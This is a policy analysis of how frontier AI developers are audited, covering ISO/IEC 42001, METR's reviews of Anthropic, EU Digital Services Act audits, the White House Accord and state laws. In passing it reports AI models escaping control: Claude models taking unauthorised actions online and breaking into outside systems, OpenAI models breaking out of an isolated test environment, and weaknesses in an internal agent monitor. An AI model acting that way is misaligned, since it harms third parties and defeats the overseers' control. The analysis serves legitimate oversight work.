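In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's management system would have had much less control over a test that a government designed and ran.

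### Which requirements the incidents might have breached

ISO/IEC 42001 does not forbid a model from breaking into another organisation's systems, so the incidents were not automatically nonconformities. An auditor would first have to establish that the certificate's scope includes hacking tests. It seems reasonable to count a test as in scope if Anthropic uses the results to decide whether and how to release a certified product, but less reasonable if the test is a research experiment on a model that no customer will use.

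If the tests were in scope, the auditor would have several requirements to consider.

| Requirement | What would show a nonconformity |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (clauses 6.1.2 and 8.2) | Anthropic's process called for assessing the tests, and nobody did |
| Use of chosen controls (clause 8.1) | Anthropic's own procedure required a check that the environment was offline, and nobody made the check |
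| Suppliers (control A.10.3) | Anthropic had no process for ensuring that a supplier's test environment fitted its own approach to responsible development |
| Monitoring (clause 9.1) | Anthropic had planned regular reviews of test transcripts, and they did not take place |
| Corrective action (clause 10) | After finding the first cases, Anthropic did not look for causes or similar cases |

The control on suppliers looks like the closest fit for the first three cases, because the misconfiguration was in another company's environment. But it only requires a process. If Anthropic had a sensible process and followed it, and the supplier still made a mistake the process could not have caught, an auditor would struggle to record a nonconformity. The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 is an imperfect fit, because it concerns a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a test before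 release is arguably none of these.

On the last row, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company identified a cause, searched for similar cases, and searched much more widely after finding that the first search had missed one, which is largely what clause 10 requires. An auditor would still want to know why the first search missed that case and whether the company's changes work.

### Effect on the certificate

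The available evidence is weak but suggests that Anthropic's certificate was unaffected. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in the industry association's public register, was still online on 1 December 2026. That register is separate from Schellman's record of valid certificates, so the entry could have stayed up after a suspension. Schellman would have to confirm the certificate's status to anyone who asked.

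Under the rules, Schellman can audit a client at short notice to investigate a complaint, and one of the organisations that Claude broke into could have complained. Schellman must suspend a certificate if the client's management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. Most suspensions last no more than six months. If the company hasn't fixed the problem by the end of the suspension, it loses all or part of its certification.

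It is less clear that Anthropic had to tell Schellman about the incidents. Anthropic must report anything that may affect its management system, which could include them, but the examples in the rules are changes of ownership, staff, sites, scope and processes, not accidents. A cautious company would report an accident anyway, but another could argue that a supplier's mistake is not evidence about its own system.

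Even without a report, the auditors should examine the incidents at their next annual visit if the tests are in scope. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to be able to trace signs of serious incidents to the responsible parts of the management system. The public may never learn what the auditors conclude, because their audit report would go to Anthropic.

### What the record can prove

The incidents do not prove that Schellman's audit was bad. The hacking tests may have been outside the audit's scope, or the auditors may have sampled other test environments and missed the faulty one. The fault may also have appeared after the audit. Anthropic may even have met every requirement and had an accident anyway.

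To judge the audit, an investigator would need the scope, the statement of applicability, the audit reports and the date the fault arose. If the auditors had examined that environment while it was connected to the internet and recorded no problem, this would count against them. An investigation by the evaluator METR could help establish the date. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks.

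A lack of serious incidents at certified developers would also be weak evidence that certification works. For illustration, if an uncertified developer had a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and certification halved this to 10%, five certified developers would have a 59% chance of getting through a year without one. If certification had no effect, they would have a 33% chance. A year without serious incidents would therefore be less than twice as likely if certification worked as if it had no effect.

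Companies also choose whether to seek a certificate. One with a large compliance department and cautious managers might be more likely to get certified and less likely to have accidents, even if the audit changed nothing. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, and a company that never read its transcripts might have reported none. Certification could make a company's record look worse if it led the company to search more thoroughly.

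Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't solve these problems. On 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. So a company with the certificate and a company that lists none had serious incidents in the same summer. But the failures were different, since Anthropic's environment was connected by mistake, and nobody knows whether the two companies ran similar numbers of tests or searched their records equally well. The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first search found three cases among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After a wider search of 481 million transcripts, the total was four, or one in about 120 million, presumably because most of the added transcripts carried little risk of this kind.

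A fair comparison would count the same kind of event per test run at certified and uncertified developers, before and after certification, with equally thorough searches. This is not feasible in practice for serious incidents. With the invented rates above, a conventional statistical test would need about 200 developer-years of data in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would take 40 years with five developers in each group.

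Smaller failures would be more informative because they happen more often. A developer could count how many of its test environments fail an independent check of their internet connection. If it brought its test teams into the certified management system a few at a time, in random order, it could compare teams already in the system with those not yet in it. The result would apply only to that company and that kind of failure, but the developer could have it within months.

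Another experiment would test how well auditors detect faults. With the certification body's agreement, a developer could plant faults in its records before an audit, such as missing test results or approvals dated after a release, and count how many the auditors found. If they found nine out of ten, a clean audit report would be much stronger evidence of sound records than if they found two.

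## Reviews and audits already carried out without a settled standard

Outsiders have already assessed frontier developers and other large technology companies without a settled standard. Evaluators have examined Anthropic's public claims about risk, and accounting and consulting firms audit large online platforms every year under an EU law that leaves many key terms undefined. Vague criteria caused only some of the difficulties they met.

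### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the speed-up. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what METR's evaluators saw inside the company.

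The closest thing to a criterion was a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote this threshold itself and had recently changed it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

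METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says METR's evaluators were inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and together did the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

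METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On an index combining many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

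These results show how much room a threshold of a factor of two leaves for judgement. An auditor could conclude that Anthropic was far from its threshold by using the analysis that gives 1.1, or well past it by using the one that gives 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scores also exaggerate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before late 2025, the baseline, was unusually slow. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Its rule uses the word "expects", which allowed it to do so without settling the measurement.

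#### What the August report left out

METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

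Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, which it considered more likely too high than too low, so METR had found an understatement rather than a false figure. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was. METR could because it had both versions, and it needed no technical standard to notice the difference.

#### Redactions and independence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended on what it had removed. In the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

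Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers accelerate. This is a better reason than embarrassment or ordinary commercial secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. However, Anthropic decided what to redact while standing to gain from secrecy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A legislature or regulator could read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

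The review also had limits unrelated to publication. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

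### Other outside reviews in 2025 and 2026

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims for a year. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), concerned the risk that Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026) and Anthropic's claims about automated research in May (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report. The terms of these reviews varied a good deal.

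| Review published | Evidence METR received | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other non-public material | Passages redacted from Anthropic's report |
| March 2026 | The unredacted report and other material | Passages redacted from Anthropic's report |
| May 2026 | The report and additional non-public material | Internal tests, monitoring and survey data behind the report |
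| October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A right of veto matters even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic could block a review, a reader who sees three favourable ones has to wonder whether it blocked a fourth. Jurkovic and colleagues reduced this doubt about their own review by reporting that they had changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks.

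The May review shows why an assessor has to decide in advance what question to answer. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR had no external criteria for assessing such an argument, so it wrote its own. It asked whether Anthropic had provided adequate information, whether the analysis was rigorous, and how the company could reduce the risk. It found that the staff survey behind the argument was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because later evidence supported it.

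By that result, Anthropic passed if the criterion is that the risk is very low, but failed if the criterion is that the report supports its conclusion. An insurer would mostly care about the risk, while a regulator that relies on such reports would have good reason to care about both.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed all four over the same month, which made comparison easier than separate reviews on separate terms would have. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies held back no additional information important to its conclusions. METR also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, a safety research group, and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it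 has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

All of these reviews dealt with selected risks or safeguards. None went through a safety framework commitment by commitment, as an auditor would.

Anthropic has since promised deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like" access and named two further evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic set them and chose the evaluators.

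### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, takes some of these choices away from the company. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population uses every month. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year.

The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the DSA and any commitments it has made under voluntary codes of conduct or crisis protocols. The scope of the first audit of X, by FTI Consulting (2024), includes both. The part on codes initially had little to cover, because the EU only brought existing codes formally under the DSA in 2025. Still, the arrangement is stronger than anything in the AI Act. A platform may refuse to sign a code, but if it signs, an outside auditor must check whether it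 complies. Signatories of the Code of Practice for AI face no such audit.

Platforms must give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Auditors may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the list of contents for the audit report, which includes the elements audited, the methodology, the main findings, and an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor recommends improvements, and the platform must adopt them or explain what it will do instead.

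The Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, which supplements the DSA, sets the rules on audit method. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the high level that accountants seek in an examination. The platform must describe its internal controls for each duty and give the auditor any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor states the criteria it used and reaches a separate conclusion on each duty.

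Under the draft regulation described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the auditor also has to analyse three kinds of risk. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service, for example because many children use it. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to prevent or catch a breach. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the breach, perhaps by sampling the wrong accounts. The same analysis would suit a frontier developer, whose auditor would want to look hardest at dangerous models with weak internal checks.

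The regulation specifies how auditors should work, but it doesn't define the DSA's terms. For instance, platforms must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors, but neither the regulation nor the DSA defines those words numerically.

#### How auditors coped with undefined terms

Auditors filled such gaps in different ways. Article 26(2) of the DSA requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising, and to make this clear to other users. An auditor could check only that the button exists, or could also test whether the label appears properly. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms that influencers commonly use. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant. Without shared guidance, a reader can't tell which platforms would still be found compliant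 under a stricter interpretation.

The rule on benchmarks also gives platforms a way to avoid a demanding test. If the law doesn't specify how fast "timely" is, the auditor may find it most convenient to use the platform's existing figure. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but a DSA auditor has to disclose the criteria, so critics can at least see and challenge them.

Auditors were also cautious where the Commission had an open investigation. KPMG (2026) compared the audits and noted that such investigations constrained the overall conclusions. FTI was an exception. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI's first audit of X made unfavourable findings even on duties that the Commission was investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round.

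X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and a new auditor can be as strict as the old one. X (2025) published BDO's 86-page report, which includes the test procedures and a conclusion for each part of each article, so outsiders can compare the two firms' work. But the DSA lets companies choose their own auditors, and every other auditor could see that X had replaced a critical one.

#### How the conclusions varied

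Compact, a Dutch professional magazine, reports that auditors examined 19 services in the first round, in 2024, and reached at least one negative conclusion on all except Wikipedia. Under the delegated regulation, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Yet most conclusions on individual duties were positive.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
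| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures come from KPMG, which itself audits platforms. Some platforms surely improved, but the figures could also reflect auditors becoming more lenient or companies learning what auditors wanted to see. Nobody can separate these explanations without testing the platforms independently. The gap between the overall opinions and the individual conclusions also suggests that an auditor of a frontier developer should report on each commitment separately, because a single "negative" could mean a late form or a missing biosecurity test.

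Companies began publishing the third round in late 2026, and not all of the reports are out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a clear change from the previous year. Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated", while Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

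So official guidance can make a vague duty more specific within about a year, much less time than a harmonised standard has taken. But FTI had reached the same conclusion in the previous round, when few companies were using the guidelines, so an auditor willing to disagree with its client can apply the word "appropriate" without waiting for a definition.

OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon go through an audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. An auditor might ask how ChatGPT treats children or handles illegal content. The DSA also mentions public security, so an auditor could ask about weapons, but nothing in it requires the auditor to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework.

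### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information for both tasks.

It helps to separate checking a company's claims from judging whether its safeguards are adequate, because the two tasks can fail for different reasons. METR could check Anthropic's August statement about acceleration by comparing it with internal figures. Judging whether a company has adequate safeguards when its research has doubled in speed requires a standard, and the only one available was in Anthropic's own policy. An auditor can therefore begin verifying claims before anyone agrees on standards.

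The proposal ranks audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is an audit of a system over a limited time, with restricted access, much like the outside testing that developers already commission. Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper scrutiny of the company. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which could make it strong enough to support an international treaty. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic went further than ordinary outside testing but fell far short of Level 4, because METR relied on records that Anthropic supplied and Anthropic could refuse requests.

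The levels measure the depth of an audit, not the strictness of its criteria, so a level 4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had met a very weak commitment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that even verifying claims can achieve much yet. She argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. In her view, shared standards could come later, and outsiders should for now investigate like scientists, publishing as much of their evidence as possible so that companies can learn from one another and other researchers can judge the evaluators.

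This seems right about loss of control, but less so about promises that a company can keep or break on a given date. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was precise enough for METR to find it misleading. Cotra's remedy also depends on publication, which a company can easily limit, as with the November redactions about six weeks after her essay.

Gomez and colleagues (December 2025) propose internal audit for frontier developers. Internal auditors are employees who check other departments and report to the board, not to the managers they check. They could examine an unreleased model or a confidential training record without negotiating redactions, and could return every month. If Anthropic's board had asked for the check on computing power that the company dropped, an internal auditor could have finished it without publishing anything.

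Internal auditors lack independence, since the company pays their salaries and can ignore their findings. Internal audit therefore works better as a supplement to outside audit than as a replacement. An outside auditor could test a sample of the internal auditors' work and, if it was sound, rely on the rest. That would leave more time for questions where the company has the strongest reasons to mislead.

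### Missing criteria and missing access

Better criteria would have solved some of the problems in these cases, but others had different causes.

| Problem | Case | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors could reach opposite results from the same data | Anthropic's threshold for faster research | Criteria: fix the measure, baseline and period |
| Auditors read one duty differently | Advertising labels under the DSA | Criteria: guidance from the regulator |
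| Readers could not check the key evidence | METR's November assessment | Access: let a public authority read the full version |
| The company dropped part of the review | Anthropic's division of computing power | Access: a right to evidence that the company cannot withdraw |
| The company replaced a critical auditor | X | Independence: let somebody else appoint the auditor |
| The evidence was weaker than it looked | Anthropic's staff survey | Skill: reviewers who know how such surveys mislead |
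| No reliable test exists | Whether a model would try to undermine human control | Research |

If a standard required developers to record how they divide computing power between capabilities and safety, and to show that record to an auditor, dropping the check would be a nonconformity. A company could still refuse to open its files, but the requirement could make the refusal visible and attach a consequence to it.

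Clear criteria also reduce how much evidence the public needs to see. Shareholders can rely on an auditor's opinion without reading the invoices behind a company's accounts because the accounting rules are public, other auditors would apply them in much the same way, and a regulator supervises the profession. Readers of METR's assessment had neither the evidence nor an agreed rule for interpreting it, so they had to trust METR's judgement on nearly everything. If the threshold had specified how to calculate the acceleration, redacting the underlying data would have mattered much less to readers, though they would still have had to trust METR to do the calculation honestly.

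An auditor's skill is the hardest of these to write into a document. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and estimated that the company's overall work had sped up by a factor of about two. A less experienced auditor with the same access and threshold could have accepted the staff's estimate and reported that Anthropic had reached six times the threshold.

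## What US law, the White House Accord and auditors say about criteria

Auditors under the Digital Services Act had to decide for themselves what some of the law's vague terms meant, and AI auditors in the United States will soon have the same problem. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The companies write most of the criteria for both kinds of audit.

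### The four layers of the Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

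1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
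4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The Accord's steps are voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether its steps should later become law. On the day of the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

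The Accord names no standard and sets no threshold. Its nearest thing to a criterion is that controls should be "operating as intended", a phrase from the second and third layers quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company designs the controls, so it also decides what they are intended to do. If one company builds a filter to block 95% of requests for help with a pathogen and another builds one to block half, both could operate as intended.

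Accountants assess whether a control's design is suitable for its purpose and whether the control operates effectively. The Accord clearly calls for auditors to assess whether controls operate effectively. It addresses design only by requiring "robust" controls, and it does not define "robust".

The clause on hacking is more useful to an auditor because it comes close to requiring a result. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor might have found no nonconformity in the cases where Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, if Anthropic had followed sensible procedures. Under the Accord, the auditor could argue that the break-ins themselves show that the controls did not ensure what they were supposed to. The first layer also covers training, which a developer might leave out of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

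The government has not supplied the missing details. Its AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force set up a working group on the Accord and commissioned a report on AI risk, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, after all the deadlines the companies have since accepted.

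### Auditors by December, standards by January

The task force and the six companies agreed on those deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and what the auditor must report |
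| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, who check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. An accountant following ISAE 3000 would hesitate to accept an assurance engagement on those terms, because it requires suitable criteria and there may be none to examine in December. The board committees could also meet on the day the standards are due, before any auditor has checked any controls against them.

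A company has reasons to hire an auditor before the standards exist. An auditor who sees a draft in January can warn the company that nobody could check a phrase like "sufficient monitoring". The auditor has no reporting deadline, so the audit itself can wait until the standards are ready. The Accord also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and METR has shown that an evaluator can learn a good deal without agreed criteria.

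An auditor who helps write the standards may later have to judge controls built on its own advice. Certification bodies are barred from advising their clients on AI, but neither the Accord nor the December statement contains such a rule. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire one "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls by examining records, but monitoring safety suggests testing models repeatedly.

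The White House calls the standards "minimum internal standards" and does not require the six companies to adopt the same ones. They might anyway, since the Accord commits them to meeting regularly to formulate updated standards and best practices. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, which would be an obvious place to draft a common standard. This would make the companies' audits easier to compare. But it would not be neutral, because the audited companies would have written it, and the strictest of them would need the others' consent.

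Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, adopt a one-page standard a month later and still meet every deadline.

### What state laws require

Three states have laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the amended RAISE Act) and Illinois, whose law closely follows the other two. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three as using one regulatory template. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

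SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches subjects including capability thresholds, the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and the incorporation of national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The duty is to describe an approach, so SB 53 does not make any particular standard compulsory. A developer could write that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses the standard for its general AI management, which would address the provision on standards without adding any limit on risk. The developer must also explain how it uses outside assessors, but does not have to hire an auditor.

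New York's law, as amended, does not require an independent audit either. Illinois requires one under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

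The auditor's criteria come mainly from the developer. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that companies must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and have independent auditors confirm "compliance with their own standards". The law, however, defines these risks as incidents in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by assisting with weapons, carrying out autonomous attacks or escaping its developer's control.

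This improves considerably on putting a safety framework inside an ISO/IEC 42001 system, because the developer cannot leave its framework out of the audit. In the earlier example, where the filter blocked 80% of attempts instead of the promised 95%, the auditor would have a clear failure to report. The audit would also cover the model itself, unlike an EN 18286 audit of a hiring tool.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that expects an auditor to check every sentence may soften its wording, as xAI did in 2025 even without such a law, or keep its firmer promises in a document the audit doesn't cover. Illinois could address this by setting minimum contents for the framework that are precise enough to audit, but requiring a developer to explain how it manages a risk is not nearly precise enough.

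California's two newer laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, regulate auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An audit under the White House Accord would probably fall under this rule only if it also examined controls that state law requires.

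The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards were still developing and California might end up with its own. Its worry about conflicting rules is reasonable, especially for companies that operate in all three states. But EN 18286 took almost 41 months and does not cover frontier models, so waiting for finished standards could take most of the decade. A register of competent auditors would still be useful if the criteria changed later. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, so at least one developer wants the government to supply some of the criteria.

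### What audit firms asked for

Two people from firms that sell audits to technology companies criticised the Accord in November. In *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026), Avani Desai argues that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic and Amazon, and Fortune discloses that the firm sells the kind of service the article discusses. Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also called for rules on auditors in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). The commercial interest is explicit in the article's summary: a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

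Both firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper or unaccredited competitors, though that does not make the rules a bad idea. Desai's example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. The order of the Accord's deadlines makes this easier. Desai also wants assessors to have access to enough evidence and the freedom to report findings the developer dislikes, which would have helped METR.

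These demands concern auditors. Desai writes only that assessors "should use defined criteria", and does not propose any or say who should write them. Yet criteria matter for Desai's main worry, that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Suppose both hired the same excellent firm with no conflicts of interest. If one developer's standard required a filter to block 95% of attempts and the other's required only that a filter exist, two favourable reports would mean very different things.

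The two articles are good evidence that audit firms see a gap in the rules on independence and competence, but very weak evidence about whether auditors have the criteria they need. Firms like Schellman are used to examining controls that clients have chosen for themselves, so they may see a client's internal standard as a normal starting point. A firm that hopes to audit frontier developers also has little to gain from telling them publicly that their limits are too vague.

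Desai also points out that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system. Evaluators know how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to judge controls and evidence. Audits under the Accord or Illinois law would need both kinds of expertise.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

The Fortune article mentions one set of criteria already on sale. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, have announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1. Desai calls it a promising step towards more rigorous assessments.

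SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of the controls at a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud provider. The accountant compares the controls with the AICPA's criteria on security and, if the company chooses, on availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

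This form of audit suits the Accord well. A Type 2 report addresses almost the same question as the third layer, and the accountant has to follow professional rules on independence and evidence. The difficulty is that the criteria cover too little. An accountant using them would check who can log in to the servers that hold a model's weights, but, unlike the Code, they do not specify a minimum attacker that the security must withstand. They also do not address what the model can do for someone with legitimate access.

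AIUC-1 comes closer. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling refunds for a shop. Certification includes technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require running the system. The standard deals mostly with business customers' concerns, such as leaked data, unreliable answers and unsafe actions. A part on harm to society also requires guardrails against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

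AIUC-1 therefore covers catastrophic risk, but only at the product level. A shop's refund agent might pass a test for refusing to discuss pathogens because the shop added a filter, even if the underlying model would help anyone who used it without the filter. Certifying one agent does not answer the more important questions for a frontier developer: what the model can do without safeguards, who inside the company uses it in that state, and at what point the developer would withhold it.

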